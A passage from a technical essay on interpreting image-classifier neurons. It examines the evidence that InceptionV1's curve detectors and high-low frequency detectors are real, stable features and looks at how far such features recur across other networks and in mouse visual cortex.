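| 4. Joint tuning | Photographs turned step by step | None |
| 5. Implementation | Weights from earlier units | Helps to name the earlier units |
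| 6. Use | Weights to later units | Helps to name the later units |
| 7. Handwritten circuit | A network with weights set by hand | None in the comparison itself |

They conclude that curves cause these units to fire and that each unit responds to a different orientation. Any other stimulus that activates the units must be rare or have a weaker effect. They don't claim to have excluded a rare second cause.

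### What the optimized image establishes

Activation maximization produces a curve for each of these units, even when a diversity term rewards differences between the images. *Zoom In* treats this as proof of a causal link, because "everything in the resulting image was added to cause the neuron to fire more".

For plain gradient ascent, the reasoning is sound. A small step of size ε along the gradient g = ∂a/∂x changes the activation by

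a(x + εg) − a(x) ≈ ε‖g‖²,

which is never negative. The curve is in the picture because putting it there raised the activation, whereas an object in a photograph may just happen to be there, like the branch under the bird.

The published recipe weakens the argument a little. In the earlier example with two waves, the gradient was (1, 3), but the rescaled coordinates turned the step into (1, 0.03). This step still raises the activation, by 1 × 1 + 3 × 0.03 = 1.09 times the step size, and the same holds in general because gᵀSSᵀg = ‖Sᵀg‖² can't be negative. But the coarse wave supplies 1 of that 1.09, even though the activation was three times as sensitive to the fine one. The finished picture therefore depends on the coordinates as well as the activation, and a fine pattern that matters to the unit may hardly appear. The optimizer Adam also carries over momentum from earlier steps, so a single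 step can lower the activation, and a diversity term adds details to make the pictures differ from one another. It is therefore too strong to say that everything in the picture is there because it raised the activation. Still, none of these settings favours one orientation, so they can't explain the differences between the units.

The same argument applies to other parts of the pictures. They also show contrasting hues on the two sides of the curve and short lines that meet it at right angles, an effect the researchers call "combing". If the curve is there because it raised the activation, so are the short lines. The researchers accept this and describe the units as slightly excited by perpendicular lines, but they don't know why. Perhaps many curves in photographs have such lines, like the spokes of a wheel or the marks on a clock face. The lines might instead help the network detect fur,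 or they might be a side effect of how the weights build a curve. The name "curve detector" leaves out the units' response to these lines.

A sufficient cause also need not be the only one. Suppose a unit's activation were

a = max(c, 0.5f),

where c measures how much curve the image contains and f how much fur. As long as c is larger than 0.5f, the gradient with respect to fur is zero. A search in which the curve takes an early lead will never add a single hair, and its final image will show a pure curve. Yet a photograph with plenty of fur and no curve would activate the unit too. Restarts would reveal the fur only if some run happened to begin with fur in the lead. The diversity term would reveal it only if the reward for being different outweighed the lost activation. If the unit added the two quantities instead, the search would put both in the picture, provided they didn't compete for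 the same pixels. So the absence of a second cause from the picture depends partly on how the unit combines its inputs, which the picture doesn't show.

The researchers rightly concluded from the diversity test only that the units don't respond about equally to several different kinds of thing. They still didn't know how the units behave below the maximum, and to find out they had to look at how 3b:379 responds to real photographs.

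### Photographs at every strength of response

Across the dataset, 3b:379 fires in about 11% of cases. Its average value before the ReLU is about −200, so it is usually well short of firing. The frequency of its activations falls exponentially with their strength, so strong ones are very rare.

The researchers sampled photographs at random from each level of activation, including levels below zero, and found a steady progression:

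- The strongest responses come from curves that look like the one in the optimized image.
- Weak responses come from imperfect curves, which are too flat, slightly off in orientation or defective in some other way.
- Values near zero mostly come from straight lines and images without arcs, along with some curves about 45 degrees off.
- The most negative values come from curves more than 45 degrees away from the unit's own orientation.

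One property, closeness to a particular curve, explains the order of the photographs from strongest to weakest activation. This is good evidence that the feature is stable across activation strengths. The ResNet-50 neuron, by contrast, responds to snow at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so no single property explains its order.

Photographs do bring back the problem of correlated objects, since many of the images that activate 3b:379 most strongly show clocks. To separate the clock from its curves, the researchers traced each response back to the previous layer, mixed3a. Before the ReLU, the value of 3b:379 is roughly a weighted sum of the mixed3a activations around it,

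p = b + Σᵢ wᵢhᵢ,

so the term wᵢhᵢ gives the contribution of unit i to the response on that particular photograph. The researchers then optimized an image for the direction in mixed3a with the weights |wᵢhᵢ|. Taking absolute values lets the picture show what lowered the response as well as what raised it. The pictures traced curves in the photographs, which suggests that clocks activate the unit because of their curves. "Roughly" is needed because a small intermediate layer with its own ReLU sits between mixed3a and the curve detectors. Olah and colleagues multiply the two sets of weights together and acknowledge that this ignores the ReLU.

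One of the researchers also labelled more than 800 photographs by hand, without seeing how strongly each had activated the unit. The sample contained a fixed number of photographs from each activation range of width 100, so that rare strong responses were well represented. "Curve" meant a curve across most of the image at about the orientation in the unit's optimized image. "Imperfect curve" meant a similar curve with at least one significant defect. A curve more than 45 degrees away counted as "opposing", and an image with no curve counted as "unrelated". The labels separated cleanly by activation. The test isn't fully independent of feature visualization, because the optimized image defined the target orientation. But the photographs could easily have failed to match that orientation, and at high activations they matched it reliably.

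The result is less clear at low activations, where the labeller had marked many of the photographs "unrelated". When the researchers traced these responses back, they found subtle curves in many of the images. They concluded that the unit had detected curves the labeller missed, and called 3b:379 a superhuman curve detector in these cases. The labeller had struggled with faint curves because looking at hundreds of curved images produced afterimages that were hard to tell from real curves.

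That may be true, but the tracing method is a poor test of it. The method draws its pictures with the mixed3a units that have the largest effect on 3b:379. These units mostly respond to lines and small curves, so the pictures will tend to contain curves whether or not a person would find one in the photograph. A second, independent labeller, or a set of photographs with faint curves added on purpose, would have been a stronger check.

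The importance of the weak responses is also hard to judge, because they are so much more common than the strong ones that the strong ones are invisible on a plot of frequency. Most photographs of curves fall among the weak or absent responses, partly because of labelling errors in that enormous group. The researchers therefore weighted each activation a by its probability p(a) to measure how much each kind of photograph contributes to the expected activation, Σ a · p(a). Suppose a unit has activation 100 in 10% of cases, 1,000 in 1% of cases and 0 in the rest. The weak responses are ten times as common as the strong ones, but each group contributes 10 to the average of 20. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the expected activation of 3b:379.

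The remaining 45% is a lot for a unit with a single function. The researchers attribute it to labelling errors and to noisy images that activate the unit by accident. But a diffuse second cause at low activation would produce the same figure, and the labels aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations. Expected activation also differs from influence on the network's output. When Oikarinen and Weng measured influence more directly in ResNet-50, most of it came from outside the strongest responses, so weak responses matter too. Max pooling in InceptionV1 is a reason to give strong responses extra weight, since it passes on only the largest value in each window. The photographs support the description "curve at this orientation" very well for strong responses and moderately well for weak ones.

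### Curves drawn by a program

The researchers wrote a program that drew curves and varied their orientation and radius separately, because photographs aren't labeled with these values.

The best drawings raised 3b:379 to 24 standard deviations above its average over the dataset. Their orientation and curvature were similar to those in the optimized image. The drawings contain no clock, fur or other object, yet they activate the unit far more than almost any photograph does, which is strong evidence that a curve alone is enough to activate it. A value of 24 standard deviations is far less improbable here than under a normal distribution, because the unit's responses have a long exponential tail. It is also the highest value among many drawings.

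The drawings also show that the unit responds to curves with a wide range of radii, and that changing the colour of the drawing or filling in the shape has little effect on the response. More tightly bent curves activate the unit over a wider range of orientations, because a short, tight arc turns through many directions and a full circle contains a curve at every orientation, while a nearly straight line contains hardly any. On a plot of response against orientation and curvature, the active region is a triangle.

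At the flat end of the triangle, the unit responds partially to straight edges in a narrow band of orientations, so it might respond to any shape at the right orientation, not just curves. The researchers couldn't draw every possible shape, so they tested angles as the most likely alternative. Each of an angle's two lines partly activated the unit when it lay along the tangent of the preferred curve. The response was strongest when both lines did, which is when the angle looks most like the curve. The researchers then rounded off the corner in stages, and the strongest response rose at every stage. So the unit does respond to fragments of its curve, but a smooth curve activates it more than any of the angles.

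The same map also shows thin streaks running through the active region. Across a streak, a barely perceptible change in the orientation or curvature of the drawing shifts the response by several standard deviations. The researchers called the curve detectors "fragile and non-robust" and saw the same problem in other families, including edge detectors as early as conv2d1. They had varied only two properties of a simple drawing, and they suspected that a search over all the pixels would find much worse cases.

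The description "fires for curves at this orientation" can therefore be right on average and still predict the response to a single image badly. The triangle's peak, width and position are stable, but the exact activation at any point varies. Some summaries of the test hide this variation. For example, the tuning plots for curve detectors in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) show only the largest response to any drawing at each angle, which would hide any streaks.

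### Turning the photographs

The fourth test takes photographs that activate one curve detector, rotates them step by step, and records the responses of the whole family. Each detector's response is bell-shaped around its preferred orientation, and as one detector stops firing, the one tuned to the next orientation starts.

Rotating a photograph changes the orientation of the curve but not the colours, textures or objects. If 3b:379 responded to clocks, it should keep firing when a photograph of a clock is rotated by 90 degrees, and there would be no reason for another unit to start firing instead. The test complements the drawings, which control the curve precisely but lack the clutter of real scenes.

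Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, express the pattern as a symmetry. Let f(x) be the list of ten activations at one position of the image, and let g be a rotation. Then, approximately,

f(g · x) = g · f(x).

The g on the left turns the image around that position, and the g on the right moves each activation to the unit for the new orientation. If the ten units were evenly spaced, a turn of 36 degrees would move each activation to the next unit. The actual spacing is less regular, and Gorton's additional curve features partly fill the gaps in the family.

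Whether the family really consists of ten separate features is another matter. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, argue that the units give a fractured view of something continuous, and one of the six original researchers is among those making the argument. Instead of splitting the layer into single directions, they split it into blocks, each a group of directions that switch on together. One block of 16 directions stayed active for drawn curves at every orientation. As the drawn curve turns through a full circle, the block's contribution to the layer's activations travels around a closed loop, which they decompose into waves:

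m(θ) = Σ_ω (c_ω cos ωθ + d_ω sin ωθ)

Here θ is the orientation of the curve, and c_ω and d_ω are vectors in the layer's activation space. The ω = 1 wave repeats after a full turn and accounts for 59% of the variance. The ω = 2 wave repeats after half a turn and accounts for 18%, and the ω = 3 wave repeats after a third of a turn and accounts for 12%. Together they account for 89%.

Adding such waves in the right proportions gives a bump at any chosen orientation. On this account, 3b:379 and the other nine units each take a different reading from the loop. The decomposition also helps explain why some related families wrap around after 180 degrees instead of 360, since their units may read mainly from the second wave.

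Each unit still has the bump that the original researchers measured, so none of this contradicts the tuning experiments. It does change what counts as the stable feature, because a different way of splitting the layer preserves the circle of orientations but not the boundaries between its ten members. This result depends on a method that assumes features have several dimensions, much as a sparse autoencoder assumes they are single directions. A large enough set of waves can also fit almost any pattern, so the researchers who used this method compared the curve block with a random baseline and report a clear difference. Their evidence comes from drawn curves, whereas optimized images of the ten units, viewed one by one, would have suggested ten separate things.

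### Building a curve from smaller curves

The first four tests examine only how the output of 3b:379 depends on its input, and the other three examine the weights.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, describe what the layers before mixed3b supply. In outline, the path to a curve detector runs like this:

1. In conv2d0, Gabor filters respond to an edge at a particular orientation, with the light side and the dark side in a fixed order. They usually come in pairs with opposite weights, so that one member covers the order that the other misses.
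2. In conv2d1, some units combine the two members of a pair. These units respond to the edge regardless of which side is light, and they are less sensitive to its exact position.
3. In conv2d2, units combine neighbouring edges into short lines and tiny curves. About a quarter of the units in this layer are line detectors.
4. In mixed3a, units combine these lines and tiny curves into early curve detectors.
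5. In mixed3b, 3b:379 and its family combine the early curve detectors, with some help from lines, into larger and cleaner ones.

The last step, from early to late curve detectors, is the best documented. The weights between one early detector and one late detector form a 5 × 5 grid, one for each relative position. When the two units have the same orientation, the positive weights trace the curve, surrounded by zeros and small negative weights. At each point along its curve, the late unit therefore adds up evidence for a smaller curve tangent to it. When the early unit has the opposite orientation, the weights along the same path are negative. When the orientations are close but not identical, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the curve where the two units line up better. The whole pattern rotates with the late unit's orientation.

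The inhibition has a visible use. The early curve detectors in mixed3a have what the researchers call echoes: each one also responds weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees. The late detectors have none. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an early "up" unit responds with 10 to an upward curve and 2 to a downward one, while an early "down" unit does the reverse. A late "up" unit gives the first a weight of +1 and the second a weight of −1:

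- upward curve: 10 − 2 = 8
- downward curve: 2 − 10 = −8, which the ReLU turns into 0

An optimized image shows only what raises a unit's activation, whereas the weights also show what lowers it. For 3b:379, the photographs confirm what the weights show, since its most negative values came from curves at very different orientations.

Olah and colleagues illustrate the curve-to-curve circuit with weight diagrams for four detectors 90 degrees apart, and say they chose these units for their clean weights and even spacing. The overview of early vision partly offsets this selection by letting readers inspect the 50 strongest connections of any unit. The weights in these diagrams also leave out the intermediate ReLU.

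Reading the weights requires knowing what the earlier units do, so the researchers label each unit in the diagrams with its optimized image. In the overview, Olah and colleagues compare this label to a variable name in a computer program. It replaces an arbitrary number with something meaningful but isn't meant to capture everything the unit does. If a label is wrong, the account of the circuit will be wrong too. The risk is modest for the units that lead up to curves, because edges and short lines are simple and the arrangement of the weights makes sense in its own right. Random labeling mistakes would hardly produce grids of weights that trace a curve and rotate with it.

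Inspecting the weights is also the most direct way to look for a second cause. If 3b:379 responded to fur as well as to curves, some strong positive weights should connect it to earlier units that detect fur. Olah and colleagues found no such weights, but they report many smaller ones whose role they don't understand. Small weights could add up, since a hundred weights of 0.01 have as much effect as one weight of 1 if their input units fire together. The inspection therefore makes a strong, separate second cause unlikely, but it provides less evidence against a weak, scattered one, which the unexplained 45% also leaves possible.

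### What later units do with the curves

The sixth test examines how later units use the curve detectors. Units in mixed4a combine the curve detectors of mixed3b to detect large circles and "evolutes", the researchers' term for curves that face away from a centre. The curve detectors also feed into units that detect spirals and other complex shapes, and into the network's first detectors of three-dimensional form. As expected for a circle detector, the positive weights from each curve detector are at the position where that detector's orientation occurs on the circle.

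The same arrangement occurs at several scales. Tiny curves in conv2d2 combine into small circles in mixed3a, just as larger curves in mixed3b combine into large circles in mixed4a. This repetition is useful evidence because the interpretation of one step predicts the weights in another.

Of the seven tests, this one bears most directly on the claim that later layers reuse features. If a unit responded to curves only as a by-product of some other computation, its connections to later layers would have no particular pattern. The orderly weights are evidence against this explanation. They don't show how much the network's classifications depend on the curve units, because a connection can make sense and still have little effect on the final scores. To find out, researchers would have to remove the curve units and measure how the network's accuracy changes.

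A unit in mixed4a, 4a:406, shows why the tests should be used together. On drawn curves alone, it looks like an impure upward-facing curve detector, with puzzling extra responses at two other angles. Photographs explain these responses by showing that the unit responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so it is better thought of as a detector for tilted circles in three dimensions. The researchers admit that the line between an abstract shape and a real-world object is a matter of judgement in this layer.

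### A network with its weights set by hand

The last test is whether the researchers understand the circuit well enough to build one. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) describe an artificial version of the curve detectors that they made without training. One of the researchers wrote a small program that set the weights according to the rules above, from edges through lines and early curves to full curves, without copying any numbers from InceptionV1. The resulting circuit has hundreds of neurons across five layers and about 50,000 parameters. Most of the parameters follow from symmetry, since the rule for one orientation gives the weights for all the others after a rotation.

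The researchers then showed drawn curves to both networks and compared the responses. Cammarata and colleagues found that the artificial units "approximate the natural ones" across a range of radii and orientations. *Zoom In* describes the resemblance as significant. Both statements describe two sets of plots that look alike, and neither amounts to a claim that the two networks agree on every image.

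This is still a demanding test, because a network built from an explanation that leaves out something essential usually won't work, however plausible the explanation seems when looking at a grid of weights. This network worked. The optimized images contributed to the researchers' understanding, but they weren't used in the comparison, so a flattering choice of regularizer couldn't have produced the match.

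The artificial network's success shows that the hand-set rules are sufficient to detect curves, but not that InceptionV1 contains nothing else. The natural units respond to curves in photographs across many colours and textures, such as a curve in a dog's fur or on the rim of a brightly coloured cup, while the artificial units aren't robust to such changes. In InceptionV1, the shape units take in increasingly sophisticated information about texture and surface appearance from layer to layer, which the hand-set rules largely leave out. The match between the two networks is therefore limited to how the curve detectors respond to shape.

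## High-low frequency detectors in other networks and in mouse visual cortex

The InceptionV1 layer mixed3a contains fifteen units that nobody on the project had expected. Each one responds to a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other. These units help test whether researchers can understand only the features they could have guessed in advance. The curve detectors in the next layer leave that question open because they surprised nobody. Biologists had already found similar cells in animals, and it is easy to guess how a network could build curve detectors and why they would be useful. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) ran several of the tests that had worked for curves on the fifteen units.

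"Frequency" here means spatial frequency, or how often light and dark alternate over a given distance in the image. Woven cloth seen up close has a high frequency, and an out-of-focus background has a low one. Researchers have since looked for these detectors in other networks, and a team studying mice has reported neurons that resemble them, so they are a good test of whether features recur.

### Fine texture beside a coarse pattern

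The optimized images for these units all show a busy pattern on one side and a smooth one on the other. When Schubert and colleagues added the diversity term for unit 3a:136, other details changed but the contrast in frequency stayed, which is good evidence of stability across runs. Some further patterns formed along the boundary, and the researchers suspect that these lie outside the part of the image that has much effect on the unit. If so, these patterns are another exception to the claim that everything in an optimized image is there because it raised the activation.

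The photographs that most strongly activate 3a:136 often show a sharp, textured object against a blurred background, such as the latticework of a microphone or the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head. Others show the brushed metal of a music player next to its shiny screen, or the text of a watermark. In these, the frequency changes where no object ends, so the unit isn't simply a boundary detector. These photographs cover only the strongest responses. For the curve detector 3b:379, researchers also sampled photographs at every level of activation. Without that step, the evidence that 3a:136 responds to the same feature at every level is weaker.

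Schubert and colleagues provided some of the missing evidence by generating images with a high frequency on one side and a low frequency on the other, then varying the direction of the change and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each unit responded to a limited range of directions, and together the fifteen units covered all directions. As with the curve detectors, rotating the pattern shifts the response from one unit in the family to the next.

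In the optimized images for high-low frequency detectors, the high-frequency side contains only greens and magentas. Schubert and colleagues traced these colors to the earlier units that supply the high-frequency signal, which also respond slightly to bright green and magenta.

### Two components in the weights

A network could use at least two methods to build a unit that responds to a change of texture in one particular direction. The earlier units might already respond to such changes, each in its own direction, and the later unit would combine those that share a direction. Alternatively, the earlier units might respond to fine or coarse texture regardless of direction, and the later unit would get its direction from how its weights to them are arranged in space. Schubert and colleagues examined InceptionV1's weights to find out which method it uses.

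For 3a:110, most of the strong weights from the preceding layer, conv2d2, come from two groups of units. One group excites 3a:110 on the left and inhibits it on the right, and the other does the reverse. The same two groups appear for all the detectors, and only the positions of excitation and inhibition change. One group seems to respond to fine textures and the other to coarse ones, as the second kind of construction would require.

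To check the grouping, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorization, a method for rewriting a large table of numbers as a sum of a few simple products. Let W_d(p, i) be the weight from unit i of conv2d2, at relative position p, to detector d. With two components, the approximation is

W_d(p, i) ≈ s_d(p) · c(i) + t_d(p) · k(i).

The lists c and k give how much each earlier unit contributes to the two components. All the detectors use the same two lists, which contain no negative numbers. The maps s_d and t_d show where each component excites or inhibits detector d, so their values can be positive or negative.

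Suppose a detector receives input from two fine-texture units and one coarse-texture unit, with weights (2, 1, −3) on the left and (−2, −1, 3) on the right. Let c = (2, 1, 0) and k = (0, 0, 3). If s is +1 on the left and −1 on the right, and t is the opposite, the formula gives all six weights. A detector for the reverse direction has the same c and k, with the signs of s and t flipped.

The split into two components depends partly on the choice to ban negative numbers from the lists. If the lists in the example could contain them, the single list (2, 1, −3) would reproduce the same weights, giving one "fine minus coarse" component instead of two. Much the same may be true of InceptionV1, because the real maps are very nearly mirror images of each other. The ban is still reasonable, since the activations of the earlier units can't be negative either.

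Each component is a direction in conv2d2, so Schubert and colleagues could make an optimized image for it. One image showed a generic fine pattern and the other a generic coarse one. These images suggested that the components represent high and low frequencies, but they can't show whether a direction responds to fine patterns in general or only to the pattern in the image. Schubert and colleagues therefore also drew waves of a single frequency at many orientations, with wavelengths from the full width of the image down to a tenth of it. The responses to these waves are the main evidence for the labels, because one component responded to high frequencies and the other to low ones, mostly regardless of orientation.

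InceptionV1's architecture may have made the factorization look cleaner. Between conv2d2 and mixed3a, the signal passes through a small intermediate layer that forces the weights into something like a sum of a few products. Schubert and colleagues point this out, and they recovered similar components in networks without such a layer. They also found that an earlier unit, unit 181 of conv2d2, doesn't fit perfectly. It already responds to contrasts of texture with a particular layout, so it looks like an ingredient for the first kind of construction. If it is one, its weights to 3a:70 should form a positive stripe down the middle, but they mostly follow the fine-texture pattern, with perhaps a slight positive bias overall.

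### How later units use the contrast

The next layer, mixed3b, combines these detectors with other signals. Unit 3b:345, for example, detects vertical boundaries between objects. It has strong positive weights from high-low frequency detectors along a vertical line, and also receives input from edge detectors, colour-contrast detectors and units that respond to the ends of lines. It responds regardless of which side has the finer texture, which makes sense because the sharp object may be on either side of a boundary.

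A later unit can also use negative weights from the relevant detectors to favour unbroken regions, because a sudden change in texture across the middle of an object is evidence that the object isn't continuous there. Unit 3b:314, which detects double boundaries, has both positive and negative weights.

To see where high-low frequency detectors matter most, Schubert and colleagues ranked the units of mixed3b by the L2 norm of their weights from the whole family. Eight of the top 20 take part in some form of boundary detection. Others detect textures, bumps, line-like shapes or, for 3b:365, an hourglass. They call boundary detection by far the main use, which is plausible, although eight out of 20 is less than half. The ranking would be more informative alongside the share of boundary detectors in all of mixed3b. The layout of the weights is better evidence of reuse than the count, because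 boundary detectors at different angles have similarly arranged weights from high-low frequency detectors at the matching angles.

### Sightings in other networks

Schubert and colleagues found similar units in three other image classifiers: AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50. Measured as a layer's index divided by the number of layers, the detectors' depth is about 33% in InceptionV1 and InceptionV4, and about 29% in AlexNet and ResNetV2-50. The agreement is striking for the deeper networks but means less for AlexNet, which has only eight layers with weights, so a shift of one layer would change its figure by more than ten percentage points.

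The units shown are individual neurons, not combinations chosen to resemble the originals, since freely chosen combinations could imitate many targets. In each network, the family of detectors covers the full circle of directions, though the exact directions differ. The researchers also found some candidates in a version of AlexNet trained on Places, a dataset of scenes rather than the objects and animals of ImageNet.

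Schubert and colleagues also compared the units' wiring across networks. They repeated the factorization in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and a ResNetV2-50, and each time got one fine component and one coarse component, again with nearly mirror-image maps. Because units with similar optimized images can be wired quite differently, the similar wiring here is much stronger evidence than the images alone that the networks have learned the same feature.

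Curve detectors also recur across networks. Olah and colleagues reported in 2020 that they had found them in every non-trivial vision model they had examined carefully. They also reported seeing a couple of low-level features form repeatedly in ordinary convolutional networks they trained from scratch on ImageNet.

Even so, Olah and colleagues fairly called this evidence "anecdotal". Each observation relies on a researcher who knows what the feature looks like and recognizes it, usually in an optimized image. Such observations don't show how many of a network's units have no counterpart in other networks. Olah and colleagues left open whether these low-level features were typical or unusual.

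They also set a demanding standard for evidence. Researchers would first characterize several features, then show that those same features, and not merely correlated ones like fur and dog detectors, form in many models. Finally, they would show that the same weights connect the features across several layers. The factorizations partly meet this last requirement, for one feature and between two layers.

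### Counting the units that match

Five years before *Zoom In*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues tried to match whole layers across networks in *Convergent Learning* (2015). They trained four networks on ImageNet, using almost the same architecture as AlexNet. The networks differed only in their random starting weights, and their accuracy ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%.

For unit i in one network and unit j in another, Li and colleagues computed the correlation over the ImageNet validation images and, in convolutional layers, over positions:

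r_ij = E[(X_i − μ_i)(Y_j − μ_j)] / (σ_i σ_j)

X_i and Y_j are the two activations, μ their means and σ their standard deviations. The researchers then looked for each unit's best partner in the same layer of the other network. Many units had almost perfect counterparts, but many others had none:

| Layer | Channels | Units with no partner above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% |
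| conv3 | 384 | 63% |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% |

A correlation of 0.5 is a fairly lenient threshold, since a unit that reaches it predicts only a quarter of the variance in its partner, but only 8% of units in conv4 reach it. AlexNet's high-low frequency detectors are in its second convolutional layer, where most units have a partner according to the table. Examples drawn from low-level features in the first third of a network therefore probably make features seem more consistent across networks than they are overall.

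A unit without a partner may still belong to a group that has one. Li and colleagues give the example of a network that represents human faces with six units while another uses five. Both networks contain the same information, but a one-to-one pairing must leave one unit over. To test for this, they predicted each unit in the second network from a weighted sum of the units in the first, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. A good prediction needed an average of 4.7 units in conv1 and 2.5 in conv2. Small groups of units therefore seem to carry the same information in both networks, but the way it is divided among the units in a group varies. Some of the apparent instability across networks is therefore instability across decompositions.

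The evidence supports that explanation only in the early layers. In conv1, the prediction error fell from 0.517 under the heaviest penalty to 0.162 under the best one. In conv4, it fell only from 0.488 to 0.423. Li and colleagues didn't fully understand why, and thought the fitting procedure might be partly responsible. For the later layers, then, they failed to find a match with two methods, but didn't show that the features differ.

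Matching becomes harder when the networks also differ in architecture and task. In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid and colleagues (2023) compared five networks that analyse images with three that generate them. One of the five had learned from class labels, one from captions and three from images alone. The researchers used a generator to produce 1,600 images, ran each analysing network on them, and resized the units' activation maps to a common grid. They then correlated every pair of units across all images and positions, regardless of layer.

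A pair counted as a match if each unit was among the other's five closest. A feature counted as common to all the networks if the same generator unit had a match in every analysing network. The method didn't need a list of concepts in advance. After merging near-duplicates, it typically yielded around 50 concepts for a dataset, including heads, hands, contours, shading and the colour red.

Optimization helped the researchers check what a unit detects, though they didn't use it to find the matches. They started from several random inputs to the generator and adjusted each until a chosen unit's activation map resembled a target map. One unit might have detected hats, but the images produced for it had only the colour red in common.

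The fifty or so concepts are few compared with the thousands of units in such networks, and correlated features, which *Zoom In* raised as a concern, remain a problem. On an image of a dog whose tongue wasn't visible, units in two of the networks both fired where the tongue would normally be. The units agreed, but "tongue" was the wrong description for at least that response. There is also a statistical problem with mutual nearest neighbours. Any two collections of units contain some, because the most highly correlated pair always qualifies, however low its correlation.

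A follow-up paper, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026), dealt with the statistical problem by also running the matching on untrained networks with random weights. These had very few matches, and the number didn't grow systematically with network size, as it did in trained networks. This time, two neurons matched only if each was the other's single closest match. The vision experiments used transformers with about 80 million to 5 billion parameters and about 40,000 to 600,000 neurons of the kind studied. They also used 50,000 images generated by diffusion models, on which the 2023 method had failed. The earlier paper attributed this to the way such models refine an image over many steps, and the follow-up used versions that need only one.

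The number of matched neurons followed a power law,

|R| = c · N^α, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7,

where N is the average number of neurons in the two networks. With α = 0.6, a network with fifteen times as many neurons has about five times as many matched ones, and their share of the total falls to about a third of what it was. Larger networks have more in common in absolute terms and less in proportion. A claim that "features recur" can therefore gain examples every year while describing a shrinking fraction of neurons.

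Dravid and colleagues propose an explanation based on superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. On their account, a few features are very useful to the network and many others are less useful. The most useful features each get a neuron almost to themselves, and these neurons are similar across networks. The rest share neurons, in combinations that differ from network to network. As a network grows, more features get their own neuron, but the number that share neurons grows faster. As this account predicts, the matched neurons were more selective in larger networks. If the account is right, many unmatched neurons represent features that the networks have in common but combine differently, so comparing individual neurons will understate how similar the networks are.

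### Comparing directions instead of neurons

To look for shared directions, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one sparse autoencoder on the final-layer activations of three networks at once: DINOv2, which learns from images alone; SigLIP, which learns from images with captions; and a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet images.

At each training step, the program picks one network i at random and turns its activations A⁽ⁱ⁾ into a short list of active concepts, Z. It then tries to reconstruct the activations of every network from that one list, using a separate dictionary D⁽ʲ⁾ for each network j:

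L = Σⱼ ‖A⁽ʲ⁾ − Z D⁽ʲ⁾‖

Anything in Z that only SigLIP represents won't help reconstruct DINOv2's activations, so the loss rewards concepts that several networks share. In the earlier studies, researchers extracted units from each network and matched them afterwards, whereas here the matching is part of training.

The resulting concepts range from colours and basic shapes to animal parts and faces in crowds. Thasarathan and colleagues report that the most widely shared concepts also tend to matter most for reconstructing the activations, which fits the idea that networks share their most useful features. They also report that DINOv2 has features the other two models lack.

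Thasarathan and colleagues then used MACO's magnitude constraint to make an optimized image of each shared concept for each network. For a concept such as "curves", the images show how each network represents the same dictionary entry. This is an attractive use of activation maximization, but the images can't show that the concept is universal, because the autoencoder had already matched it across the networks. Since the autoencoder was trained to find common entries, the existence of a common dictionary is weak evidence by itself. The quality of the reconstructions counts for more, since a list from one network can predict another's activations only if the two networks have something in common. Joint training also produced some concepts that didn't appear when an autoencoder was trained on each network separately. The separate autoencoders may have missed real features, or the demand for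 agreement may have created some. In either case, these concepts are not stable across decompositions.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* instead examined each network by itself, training autoencoders on every layer of three transformers and labelling 6,600 features by hand. These features included curve detectors in the second layer of a transformer trained on ImageNet. Each detector had its own preferred angle, and together they covered the full range of angles. A transformer has no convolutional filters after its first step, so the recurrence of curves there can't be a by-product of convolution.

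The study also traced one curve circuit. In the transformer's first layers, colour-contrast features feed a line detector, line detectors feed a curve detector, and curves and lines together feed a detector for the upper half of a round shape. InceptionV1 builds its curves in much the same order. This evidence comes closer to the 2020 standard than any count of correlated units, because it compares a sequence of steps across very different architectures. But the method averages over all the patches of the image, so it shows that line features contribute to a curve feature but not that they lie along the curve. That arrangement was the most convincing part of the InceptionV1 circuit. The evidence is also a worked example of one feature, much like the 2020 observations.

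### Two-part receptive fields in mice

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues speculated that artificial networks might predict a feature that biologists didn't know about and then found in the brain. This would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. Some neuroscientists had told them that high-low frequency detectors might be a candidate.

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, have now described something close to one. They studied neurons in V1, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. A living neuron has no gradient that an optimizer can follow, so they worked with a stand-in:

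1. On the first day, an awake mouse saw 5,100 ImageNet photographs for half a second each, while a microscope recorded the activity of thousands of neurons.
2. Overnight, the researchers trained small convolutional networks to predict every neuron's response to any image.
3. They used activation maximization on this model to find each neuron's most exciting image. They then made 20 further images that differed from one another as much as possible, with the condition that each had to reach at least 85% of the maximum predicted response.
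4. On the second day, they showed the images to the same neurons in the same mouse.

The third step resembles the diversity term in *Feature Visualization*, but uses a fixed floor instead of an arbitrary trade-off between activation and difference. The fourth step checks the model, which studies of image networks don't need to do because they optimize images on the network itself. The model was good but imperfect, with a median correlation of 0.71 between predicted and recorded responses after correction for noise. On the second day, the varied images produced 75% of the response to the most exciting image, compared with a predicted 85%.

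For many neurons, the 20 images had a common structure. One part of the receptive field (the area of the image that affects the neuron) always contained the same pattern in the same place. The other part contained a texture that could shift freely. Ding and colleagues call this "bipartite invariance". To test the description, they built new images from it and compared the responses in living mice with those to the original varied images:

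| Images shown | Response relative to the varied images |
|---|---|
| One part fixed, the other filled with pieces of a texture | 86% |
| Pieces of a texture over the whole receptive field | 31% |
| The most exciting image, altered in random ways | 55% |
| Photographs resembling the most exciting image | 63% |

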